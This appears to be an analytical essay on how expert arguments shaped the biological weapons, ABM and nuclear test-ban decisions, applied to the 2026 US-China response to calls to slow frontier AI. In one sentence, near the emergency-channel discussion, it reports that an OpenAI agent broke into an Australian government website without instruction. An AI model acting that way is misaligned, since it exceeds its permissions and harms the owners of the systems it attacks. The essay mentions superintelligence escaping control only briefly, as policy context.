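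Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only one section of the paper had mattered to Nixon. That section, on the president's authority and credibility, borrowed a newspaper editorial's point that a president who had renounced disease as a weapon would look inconsistent if he kept bacterial toxins. If this is right, an outsider's paper persuaded a president to go further than his adviser had recommended. But Meselson was recalling a conversation about his own success decades later, and by the same account Nixon didn't much care about toxins.

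Given Laird's request, a review would probably have happened without Meselson. His argument may have made it more thorough and given Nixon a positive reason to act, but it met very little resistance. The decision also did not depend on trusting other countries. The United States could still deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons, even as the Soviet Union went on to expand its own programme enormously.

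### Missile defence

In the 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, came to believe that these would make everyone worse off. His reasoning was a version of the security dilemma:

1. Each side wants to be sure that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, because that is what deters the attack.
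2. If one side builds a missile defence, the other can no longer be sure.
3. The other side adds missiles until it is sure again.
4. Extra missiles cost less than the defences needed to stop them.
5. So the side that builds the defence spends more, ends up no safer and faces a larger arsenal.

Suppose a defence that stops 200 warheads costs $20 billion, and 200 more warheads cost $5 billion. Once both sides have spent the money, as many warheads get through as before, and the defender has paid four times as much as the attacker.

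McNamara first had to make this case within his own government. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) lists missile defence among five major issues on which he and the Joint Chiefs still disagreed that December. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that President Johnson called in the chiefs and all four people who had served as presidential science adviser a month later. Herbert York, who was also there, later recalled that none of the scientists said yes when asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and should be built.

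The Soviet leaders first heard the American case in June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). They received it badly. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin thought this was a commercial way to look at the problem. When McNamara argued over lunch for a freeze on missile defences, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave what Time's *Foreign Relations* called the standard answer, that the Soviet Union needed them to protect itself from American missiles. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk.

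The setting probably didn't help. That August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately told an American official that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited him. Dobrynin also hinted at a long debate in Moscow, in which opponents of an agreement used technical arguments that diplomats could not answer. So the American case had not persuaded Kosygin, but some people in his government were taking the question seriously.

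Over the next four years the Soviet position changed almost completely. In June 1968 Gromyko announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on missile defences as well as offensive weapons. By 1971 Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles at the same time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later agreement cut this to one site.

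In 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler gave the best-known explanation based on ideas. He argued that a small community of American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control, that the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. Meetings between scientists helped it spread. At a 1964 meeting in India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues, who were not convinced at the time. In Adler's view, Soviet leaders gradually learned that missile defences could make their country less safe.

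Sceptics think the Soviet government was simply afraid of American technology. The Soviet missile defence around Moscow worked poorly, and the United States seemed likely to build a better one. The timing gives this view some support, because Gromyko made his announcement three days after the US Senate refused to delay a new American system. But governments rarely change a major policy in three days, and Dobrynin had mentioned the debate in Moscow ten months earlier.

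Later Soviet behaviour also suggests that the conversion was incomplete. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow and went on adding large offensive missiles. In the 1980s it built a radar near Krasnoyarsk and eventually admitted that this broke the treaty.

The two explanations overlap more than the dispute implies, since fear of the other side's defences is the second step of McNamara's argument. Fear explains why Soviet leaders wanted to stop the American system, but it explains less well why they chose a treaty that also restricted their own when they could have just built more missiles. The American experts had supplied the option of a treaty and the reasons for thinking it safe.

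*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, and that American supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union. The historian James Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements fitted well with the ideas of Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of arms control. But Nixon still wanted nuclear superiority, so the agreements don't show that he had adopted Schelling's ideas. His missile defence programme was also in trouble in Congress, where an amendment to block it had failed in 1969 on a 50–50 tie, so he was trading away something he might have lost anyway.

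The same two governments heard similar warnings about missiles with several warheads (MIRVs) in the same years, but did not limit them in 1972. MIRVs were cheap and hard to count, whereas missile defences were expensive, might not have worked, and needed huge radars that took years to build in full view of satellites. The experts' argument was probably necessary for the treaty to take the form it did, but it succeeded against the weapon that was easier to give up.

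### China and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, less than two months after its last announced test. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve a large American lead in experience. More tests would also have helped China develop the smaller warheads it was working on for new missiles.

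The treaty was part of a wider change in China's approach to arms control. Gill and Medeiros point out in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that from 1992 China signed three major arms control treaties it had attacked for years. From the late 1980s, Chinese weapons scientists also met regularly with American ones, and a generation of Chinese diplomats built careers on arms control talks in Geneva.

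The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States*, argues that this contact changed Chinese policy. He separates three ways in which it could do so:

- Mimicking: newcomers to an institution copy how the others talk and behave, because they don't yet know what else to do.
- Social influence: officials want praise and status from the other members and want to avoid their disapproval.
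- Persuasion: officials come to believe something new.

Only the last of these is persuasion in the sense used here, and Johnston treats the test ban mainly as an example of social influence. Chinese diplomats did not want the world to see China as the country that blocked a popular treaty, and a diplomat can sign for that reason without changing any belief about what China needs for its security.

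*Coercive Engagement* also argues that "rhetorical coercion" led China to accept a treaty that damaged its relative power, even though the United States had neither threatened nor paid it. China had said for decades that it favoured complete nuclear disarmament, and in 1993 it had publicly supported finishing a test ban by 1996. The United States and others held it to those statements, so by 1996 refusing to sign would have made Beijing look dishonest.

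A more material explanation for China's signing of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is that it had already got most of what it needed from testing. It kept testing during the negotiations and stopped only after finishing a series of tests. The treaty would also stop the United States from testing new designs and make it harder for India to develop an arsenal. China faced some material pressure too, not from the United States but from Japan, which suspended most of its grant aid in 1995 in protest at the tests.

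China's conduct in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests that it signed more from reluctance than conviction. Until June 1996 it demanded an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and it held out for rules that made inspections harder to start. It has never ratified the treaty, though neither has the United States, and the treaty is not in force. But China has not announced a nuclear test since 1996, even though the pressure of the negotiations ended long ago. Some of its specialists may have come to believe that the ban was good for China, but the decision to sign seems to have depended more on China's reputation and on the tests it had already completed.

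### What happens when states argue

The three cases bear on a debate among scholars of international relations about whether governments ever persuade each other. Most models treat negotiation as bargaining, in which each side knows what it wants and exchanges offers and threats. Risse (2000), in *Let's Argue!*, proposed that officials sometimes debate whether a claim is true or a principle is right, and are prepared to change their position if the other side has the better case. Risse (2004), in *Global Governance and Communicative Action*, describes this as a way of learning, in which governments can reconsider their interests in light of new facts and moral arguments.

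Argument can matter even if, as a sceptic could say, diplomats are paid to win and not to seek the truth. Ulbert, Risse and Mueller (2004) found that even calculating negotiators have to give serious reasons if they want to influence the talks, and that those who just repeat the same lines tend to lose influence. Because of this, they concluded that researchers' inability to establish negotiators' real attitudes matters less than one might expect.

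*The false promise of the better argument* (Hanrieder 2011) criticises theories in which the better argument wins. These theories use "better" both to judge an argument and to explain why it succeeded, which are different things. McNamara's argument was as good in 1967, when Kosygin rejected it, as in 1972, when Moscow accepted it, so its quality alone cannot explain the change.

Christian Grobe's theory of "functional persuasion" assumes more ordinary negotiators, whose governments have settled interests but can be wrong about how to serve them. An argument works when it gives a government new information about how to serve its interests, even if that government is completely selfish. It should fail when the government already knows the facts or when the facts don't bear on its interests.

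Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson think an argument can succeed without convincing the opponent. In their account, a speaker addresses an audience that the opponent cares about and ties a demand to something the opponent has already endorsed. The opponent gives way after running out of replies that the audience would accept. One of their examples is the Druze, an Arab minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. The Druze used that service to demand equal treatment as citizens, and Israeli leaders could not easily deny that soldiers deserved full rights.

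These theories predict different things. If Grobe is right, new information should change policy even when it is shared in secret, whereas the method Krebs and Jackson describe needs an audience and an earlier promise. The genuine argument Risse describes should sometimes change the mind of the side that started it.

Grobe's theory fits the decision on biological weapons best. Officials examined the programme in a secret review and found it did not serve American interests. The toxins decision looks more like the cornering that Krebs and Jackson describe, because Nixon apparently learned little about toxins but worried about contradicting his public promise. Cornering and social influence also explain China's signature fairly well.

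Missile defence is the best candidate for Risse's kind of argument, but there is little evidence that it happened at the negotiating table. The arguing that mattered may have taken place inside each government and drawn on foreign ideas. In Washington, McNamara and the scientists argued with the Joint Chiefs, and by Dobrynin's account something similar happened in Moscow. Diplomats who hear an argument from abroad may then have to persuade their own military of it, without help from the person who made it.

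Each theory suggests a different approach to AI. If Grobe is right, test results should help persuade leaders who are unsure whether superintelligence can be controlled, but not leaders who already accept the risk and want to win anyway. Campaigners could also try to pressure governments with their own statements, since both the United States and China signed the declaration of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from advanced AI. But the signatories did not promise to halt anything, so a government can cite the declaration and continue developing AI. This kind of pressure also leaves the government's beliefs unchanged, and a government that signs an agreement to protect its reputation has a reason to cheat if it can do so secretly.

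### Which of these conditions AI meets

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Missile defence, 1972 | Nuclear tests, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of what the state gave up | Very low for a nuclear power | Doubtful, and expensive | Moderate |
| Did the rival have to reciprocate? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could others check compliance? | Barely | Yes, mainly by satellite | Mostly, though very small tests are hard to detect |
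| Main opponents at home | Joint Chiefs | Military leaders in both countries | Probably the armed forces and weapons scientists |
| Trusted insider | Meselson, through Kissinger | McNamara in Washington, and perhaps scientists in Moscow | Arms control specialists and diplomats |

None of these governments gave up something it thought would decide a war. AI is different at present, because many American and Chinese officials expect it to be a major source of military power. That could change if they came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. The National Security Council staff saw the difficulty of controlling germ weapons as a drawback, and a superintelligence that escaped its owner's control would be even less useful as a weapon than germs that drift with the wind.

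Nixon could also give up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons for the same purpose. A government might similarly keep its existing military AI and give up only superintelligence, which would be much easier to accept than a general halt. But existing systems might be no match for a rival's superintelligence, so the comparison holds only if the rival stops too.

Almost any leader needs reciprocity. Biological weapons were the only one of the three that a state gave up unilaterally, and verification mattered least in that case because the United States was safe even if the Soviet Union cheated.

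AI partly meets the condition that compliance can be checked. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as missile-defence radars, but their computations are as hard to observe from outside as the number of warheads on a missile.

Limits on AI face much stronger domestic opposition than the limits in any of the three cases did. The germ weapons programme had few defenders outside the military, and missile defence had contractors but no large civilian market. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs supported the agreements with Moscow on the understanding that other weapons would go ahead, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. A government might win over some AI companies with a similar trade, such as a guaranteed market for systems below an agreed limit. Investors who are counting on superintelligence would be harder to compensate.

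A trusted insider may be the easiest condition to meet, and some governments may already have one for AI. A commenter on *Linkpost*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Adler's history as evidence that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions, and has applied that history to military AI. Meselson is more cautious, and told Rezek that scientists' influence depends heavily on how individual scientists get on with a particular president or senior cabinet member, and that not every president has had a close science adviser.

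AI has many experts with access to officials, but a lot of the best-informed ones work for companies that would lose money from a halt. Meselson had no financial stake in anthrax. A joint halt would also need trusted people in both capitals, and outsiders cannot easily place them there. Meselson first made his argument six years before Nixon acted on it, and eight years passed between the physicists' meeting in India and the ABM Treaty.

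## How Washington and Beijing answered the 2026 appeals to slow AI

In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly called for AI development to slow down, and President Trump rejected their appeal within a day. This is the closest any episode has come to testing whether warnings about AI can change a government's course. The argument was not the strongest possible, because the people making it sell the technology and asked only for a slower pace, which is much less than a halt.

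### The appeal

The first appeal came in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

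They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reasoning, which was close to the trust game, was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist.

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote he had become convinced over the previous few months that spending more on safety was not enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work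 could keep up. He wanted independent auditors to check the companies and governments to cooperate on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed in social media posts that the pace should be slower.

Amodei also wrote that progress would "still seem fast". He argued that the plan needed cooperation between the US and China but warned that China must not become the dominant AI power, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A Chinese official could therefore read the essay as an invitation to slow down and stay behind.

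### Trump's refusal

A reporter put the question to Trump on Sunday 13 September, while he was watching a golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, recorded his reasons:

- The dangers were not real. "Negative forces", which he did not identify, were "bringing up things that won't happen".
- The United States was ahead of China, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".
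- Winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

He also said that "we can put guardrails" but didn't describe any. His first and third reasons don't fit together well, because if the dangers won't happen, there is no need to win a race to deal with them. He may have meant that AI had ordinary risks, such as misuse by criminals, and that only the talk of catastrophe was false.

Trump also called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each government treated the same warning as a trick to benefit the other, and they can't both be right.

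David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. That is a fair challenge to any one of them, but the employees had already explained in July why a company that slows down alone expects to lose ground. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break antitrust law unless the government approved it. The companies had asked the government to help with this problem.

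### The response in Congress

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, took a position between Trump and the executives. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", which suggests that he took loss of control more seriously than Trump did. But he also said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security, and that nobody needed to panic. He proposed one big meeting of the industry's leaders.

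Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for decisive action to slow AI development and cited the chief executives in support. He criticised the Republicans for letting members go home for the last part of September. Neither leader proposed a specific measure. Superville and Tang note that Congress had failed for years to pass even narrow rules for AI.

Trump continued to support data centre projects without clear backing from voters. People in both parties were complaining about the land, water and electricity they use, and candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from the projects.

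### What the two governments agreed in September

Trump's refusal did not stop his government from talking to China about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent part of the following weekend trying to set up an emergency channel with Chinese officials, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these talks within a round of trade negotiations. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes the passages on AI from both:

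| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| For emergencies | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

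The American name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The Dialogue could therefore meet for years without discussing systems that far exceed human ability. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses only "AI".

Neither text limits what anyone may build, requires slower development or provides for any inspection. Berkowitz notes that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

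The channel could still be useful. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without anyone telling it to. If a Chinese company's agent did the same to an American power company, Washington might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the channel would not make such agents rarer or less capable.

### The task force and the divided Cabinet

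Trump also set up a "super intelligence" task force. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported on 6 October that it would work for 120 days, which means it should finish around the end of January 2027. Its members disagree about how much government AI needs:

- Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight. They have encouraged a voluntary scheme in which the Commerce Department reviews new models, and which has already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
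- Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon distrust anything that might slow development, or that might protect the leading companies from competition.
- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the president's "AI czar" at the start of October. Officials expect him to hold the group together.

Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force and also runs the federal government's personnel office, told Curi that detailed legislation would quickly go out of date. He and other officials prefer outside audits whose results go to company boards. Shareholders could sue a board that ignored a bad audit, and the officials think this threat would work about as well as a regulator. It might work for dangers that would hurt the share price in time for someone to sue, but nobody could sue after a real loss of control.

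On the main question, Kupor said there was "no daylight" between Trump and his officials, because "we need to win". So the factions are arguing about oversight of a race they all support. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) argues that this had left the White House fairly isolated by late September, and observes that even Xi sounded more cautious than Trump.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

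By late October, officials on both sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Bessent gave the fullest American account of the Dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. As The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* reports, he said that the two governments would

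- compare their methods of testing advanced models before release,
- make sure that people stay in charge of what AI does, and
- warn each other if one of their strongest models causes serious trouble.

Bessent did not commit to limiting the speed of development and warned that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the same event, adds that he expected "super intelligence" to be a main subject of the talks in Shenzhen.

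Two days earlier, CBS had released an interview in which Trump said he didn't mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. He was wrong about Chinese law, which has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, although the rules are largely about controlling what the chatbots say. An adviser could quickly correct this belief, which is part of the president's stated case.

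Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. On 16 November his government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

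Bessent announced the most concrete result on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so this would extend an existing principle to other weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the commitment would work. The agreement also places no limit on how capable an AI may become. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

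It is unclear whether the Dialogue met in November. Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' discussions but mention no separate session of officials. If officials did meet, they had published no result by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What China says, and whether it is racing

Chinese officials have sounded more worried about AI than Trump has, but they have not offered to slow down either. During his visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). He proposed that the two countries keep discussing risks and benefits and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Foreign minister Wang Yi said afterwards that the two countries should use their respective strengths and stop guarding against each other, according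 to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On 28 September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Most of these statements focus on the danger of people misusing AI. A commentary of 1 October from the state-run China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), lists disinformation, leaks of personal data, biased algorithms and malicious use. It mentions keeping AI systems controllable further down, as one of several subjects for the Dialogue. Xi's phrase about human control could refer to preventing a superintelligence from escaping, but it could equally mean that the Communist Party should be able to tell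 companies what their chatbots may say.

This rhetoric is weak evidence, because a country that is behind has every reason to recommend caution to the country in front, whatever it is doing in its own laboratories. Behaviour is better evidence, but the little that emerged in the autumn points in different directions. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American rules let them buy. A country rushing to build superintelligence would normally take every good chip it could get. But Bessent's explanation was that China wanted to build up its own chip industry, which would make sense for a government planning a long race. Washington also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale by "distillation", which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Such copying shows a determination to keep up,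 but commercial competition would explain that just as well as a race to superintelligence.

None of this overturns Rendall and colleagues' conclusion that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence. It doesn't confirm that conclusion either, because Chinese officials could have said the same things in public if the country had a secret programme.

### How far the appeal got

The appeal failed with Trump, the person who mattered most, at the first of the five steps from argument to lasting policy. He said that the things people were warning about would not happen. A president trapped by a rival would instead say, roughly, that the danger is real and he would like both countries to stop, but that he can't stop while China continues. Truman and Acheson were close to that position on the hydrogen bomb.

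The two kinds of refusal call for different remedies. More evidence about AI would do little for a trapped president, who needs inspectors, early warning of cheating and some reason to trust Beijing. An unpersuaded president has to believe AI is dangerous before he will see a need for inspectors. Trump's remarks about China make him sound trapped, but his remarks about the danger make him sound unpersuaded, at least in public.

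Because the first step failed, the episode provides little evidence about the second and third. Nobody found out whether a frightened American president would choose to slow down, or whether Xi would do the same. The governments' agreements resemble the small first moves that Jervis and Kydd recommend for building trust, but they were too small to reveal much, since a government that had decided to race would also want a telephone line for accidents. The American chip restrictions put the burden on China, and Beijing probably saw them as an attempt to win.

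The task force provides slight evidence about the fourth step, carrying out a decision. Even modest oversight has powerful opponents inside the administration, and new models are reviewed only if companies volunteer them. On the fifth step, very little in the announced measures could bind another president. The task force is temporary, and the other measures are voluntary reviews and statements of intent.

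The appeal did have some effect, though. Before the end of September the two governments had a forum and an emergency channel for AI, and the speaker of the House was talking about runaway AI. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the executives, because the summer's incidents were also alarming and the governments needed results to announce for Xi's visit. What Trump himself said hardly changed. On 13 September, 8 November and 19 November he said he was willing to have guardrails, without saying what they would be.

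### Refusing from in front

Trump's belief that the United States is ahead makes his refusal harder to explain by the security dilemma. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a state with a large lead can be careful because it will probably win anyway. The table shows how large a risk of losing control a leader in this model would have to believe in before pausing became the better choice. In this example, the leader thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as victory would be good, and racing brings the same speed gain as in the earlier examples.

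| Chance of winning if both sides make the same choice | Risk needed to pause if the rival pauses | Risk needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 3.9% | 15% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 22% |
| 10% | 12% | 34% |

Under the model, a president who was 90 percent sure of winning and put the risk at 6 percent should slow down whatever China did. China, with a 10 percent chance of winning, would have to put the risk twice as high even to join a mutual pause. The model fits this case fairly well because its "pause" is only a temporary slowdown, roughly what Amodei asked for.

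So if Trump really thinks the lead is large, fear of China cannot be the whole explanation. He may put the risk very low, which is what he said. He may care less about a catastrophe than the leader in the table does. Or he may expect benefits from speed that the model leaves out, such as economic growth and the goodwill of investors. The last explanation is plausible given how much money the industry is spending, but its best-known people had just asked him to slow AI down, and voters' complaints about data centres also gave him a reason to be cautious.

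This inference depends on taking Trump at his word, but he may have been hiding his fear for bargaining purposes. Xi was due in Washington ten days later, and admitting fear would have made Trump the side that needed a deal. Jervis lists pretending not to understand a danger among the tactics of such bargaining. Bessent's efforts the following weekend are consistent with this explanation, but also with a simpler one, in which the administration worried about Chinese cyberattacks and accidents and thought the rest was nonsense. Trump was still rejecting strong regulation on 19 November, when the bargaining over the channel was finished and he would have had little reason to keep pretending.

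Who made the appeals may have mattered as much as their content. The companies asking for a slowdown were in the lead, and a coordinated slowdown would help them stay there. They could also afford independent audits more easily than smaller competitors could. Sacks and Michael were already suspicious of this. The appeal was not simply self-serving, because a slowdown would cost the companies revenue too. But governments can ignore useful advice because of its source, as Spanish councils did when free advice came from the wrong think tank. Coxon had at least given up his job, but he came from the same industry. No government scientist joined the executives in saying that the tests supported them. The Commerce Department's reviews could eventually change this, because they let officials see for themselves what the newest models do.

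Trump also had little time to be persuaded. He answered a reporter's question one day after a long essay appeared, and there is no sign that he had read it. His answer is good evidence of what he believed on 13 September, but weak evidence of how months of private briefings from people he trusts might affect his views.

Trump may also think the American lead is fragile. He spoke of falling into second place, and Johnson spoke of losing the country's edge. If the lead gives the United States only a 70 percent chance of winning, the risk needed to justify slowing down unilaterally rises to 15 percent, and an official could take the danger fairly seriously but still put the risk below that. Chinese developers' distillation of American models makes the lead look even weaker, but they would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Bessent, however, thinks China is probably many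 years behind in chips.

A fragile lead is a reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but the executives had not asked it to. Amodei wanted cooperation with China, and Coxon spoke of "mutual slowing". If the president believed in the danger and feared losing the lead, he had a strong reason to raise a mutual slowdown with Xi at one of their two summits. He may have done so privately, but neither government's account of either meeting mentions it.
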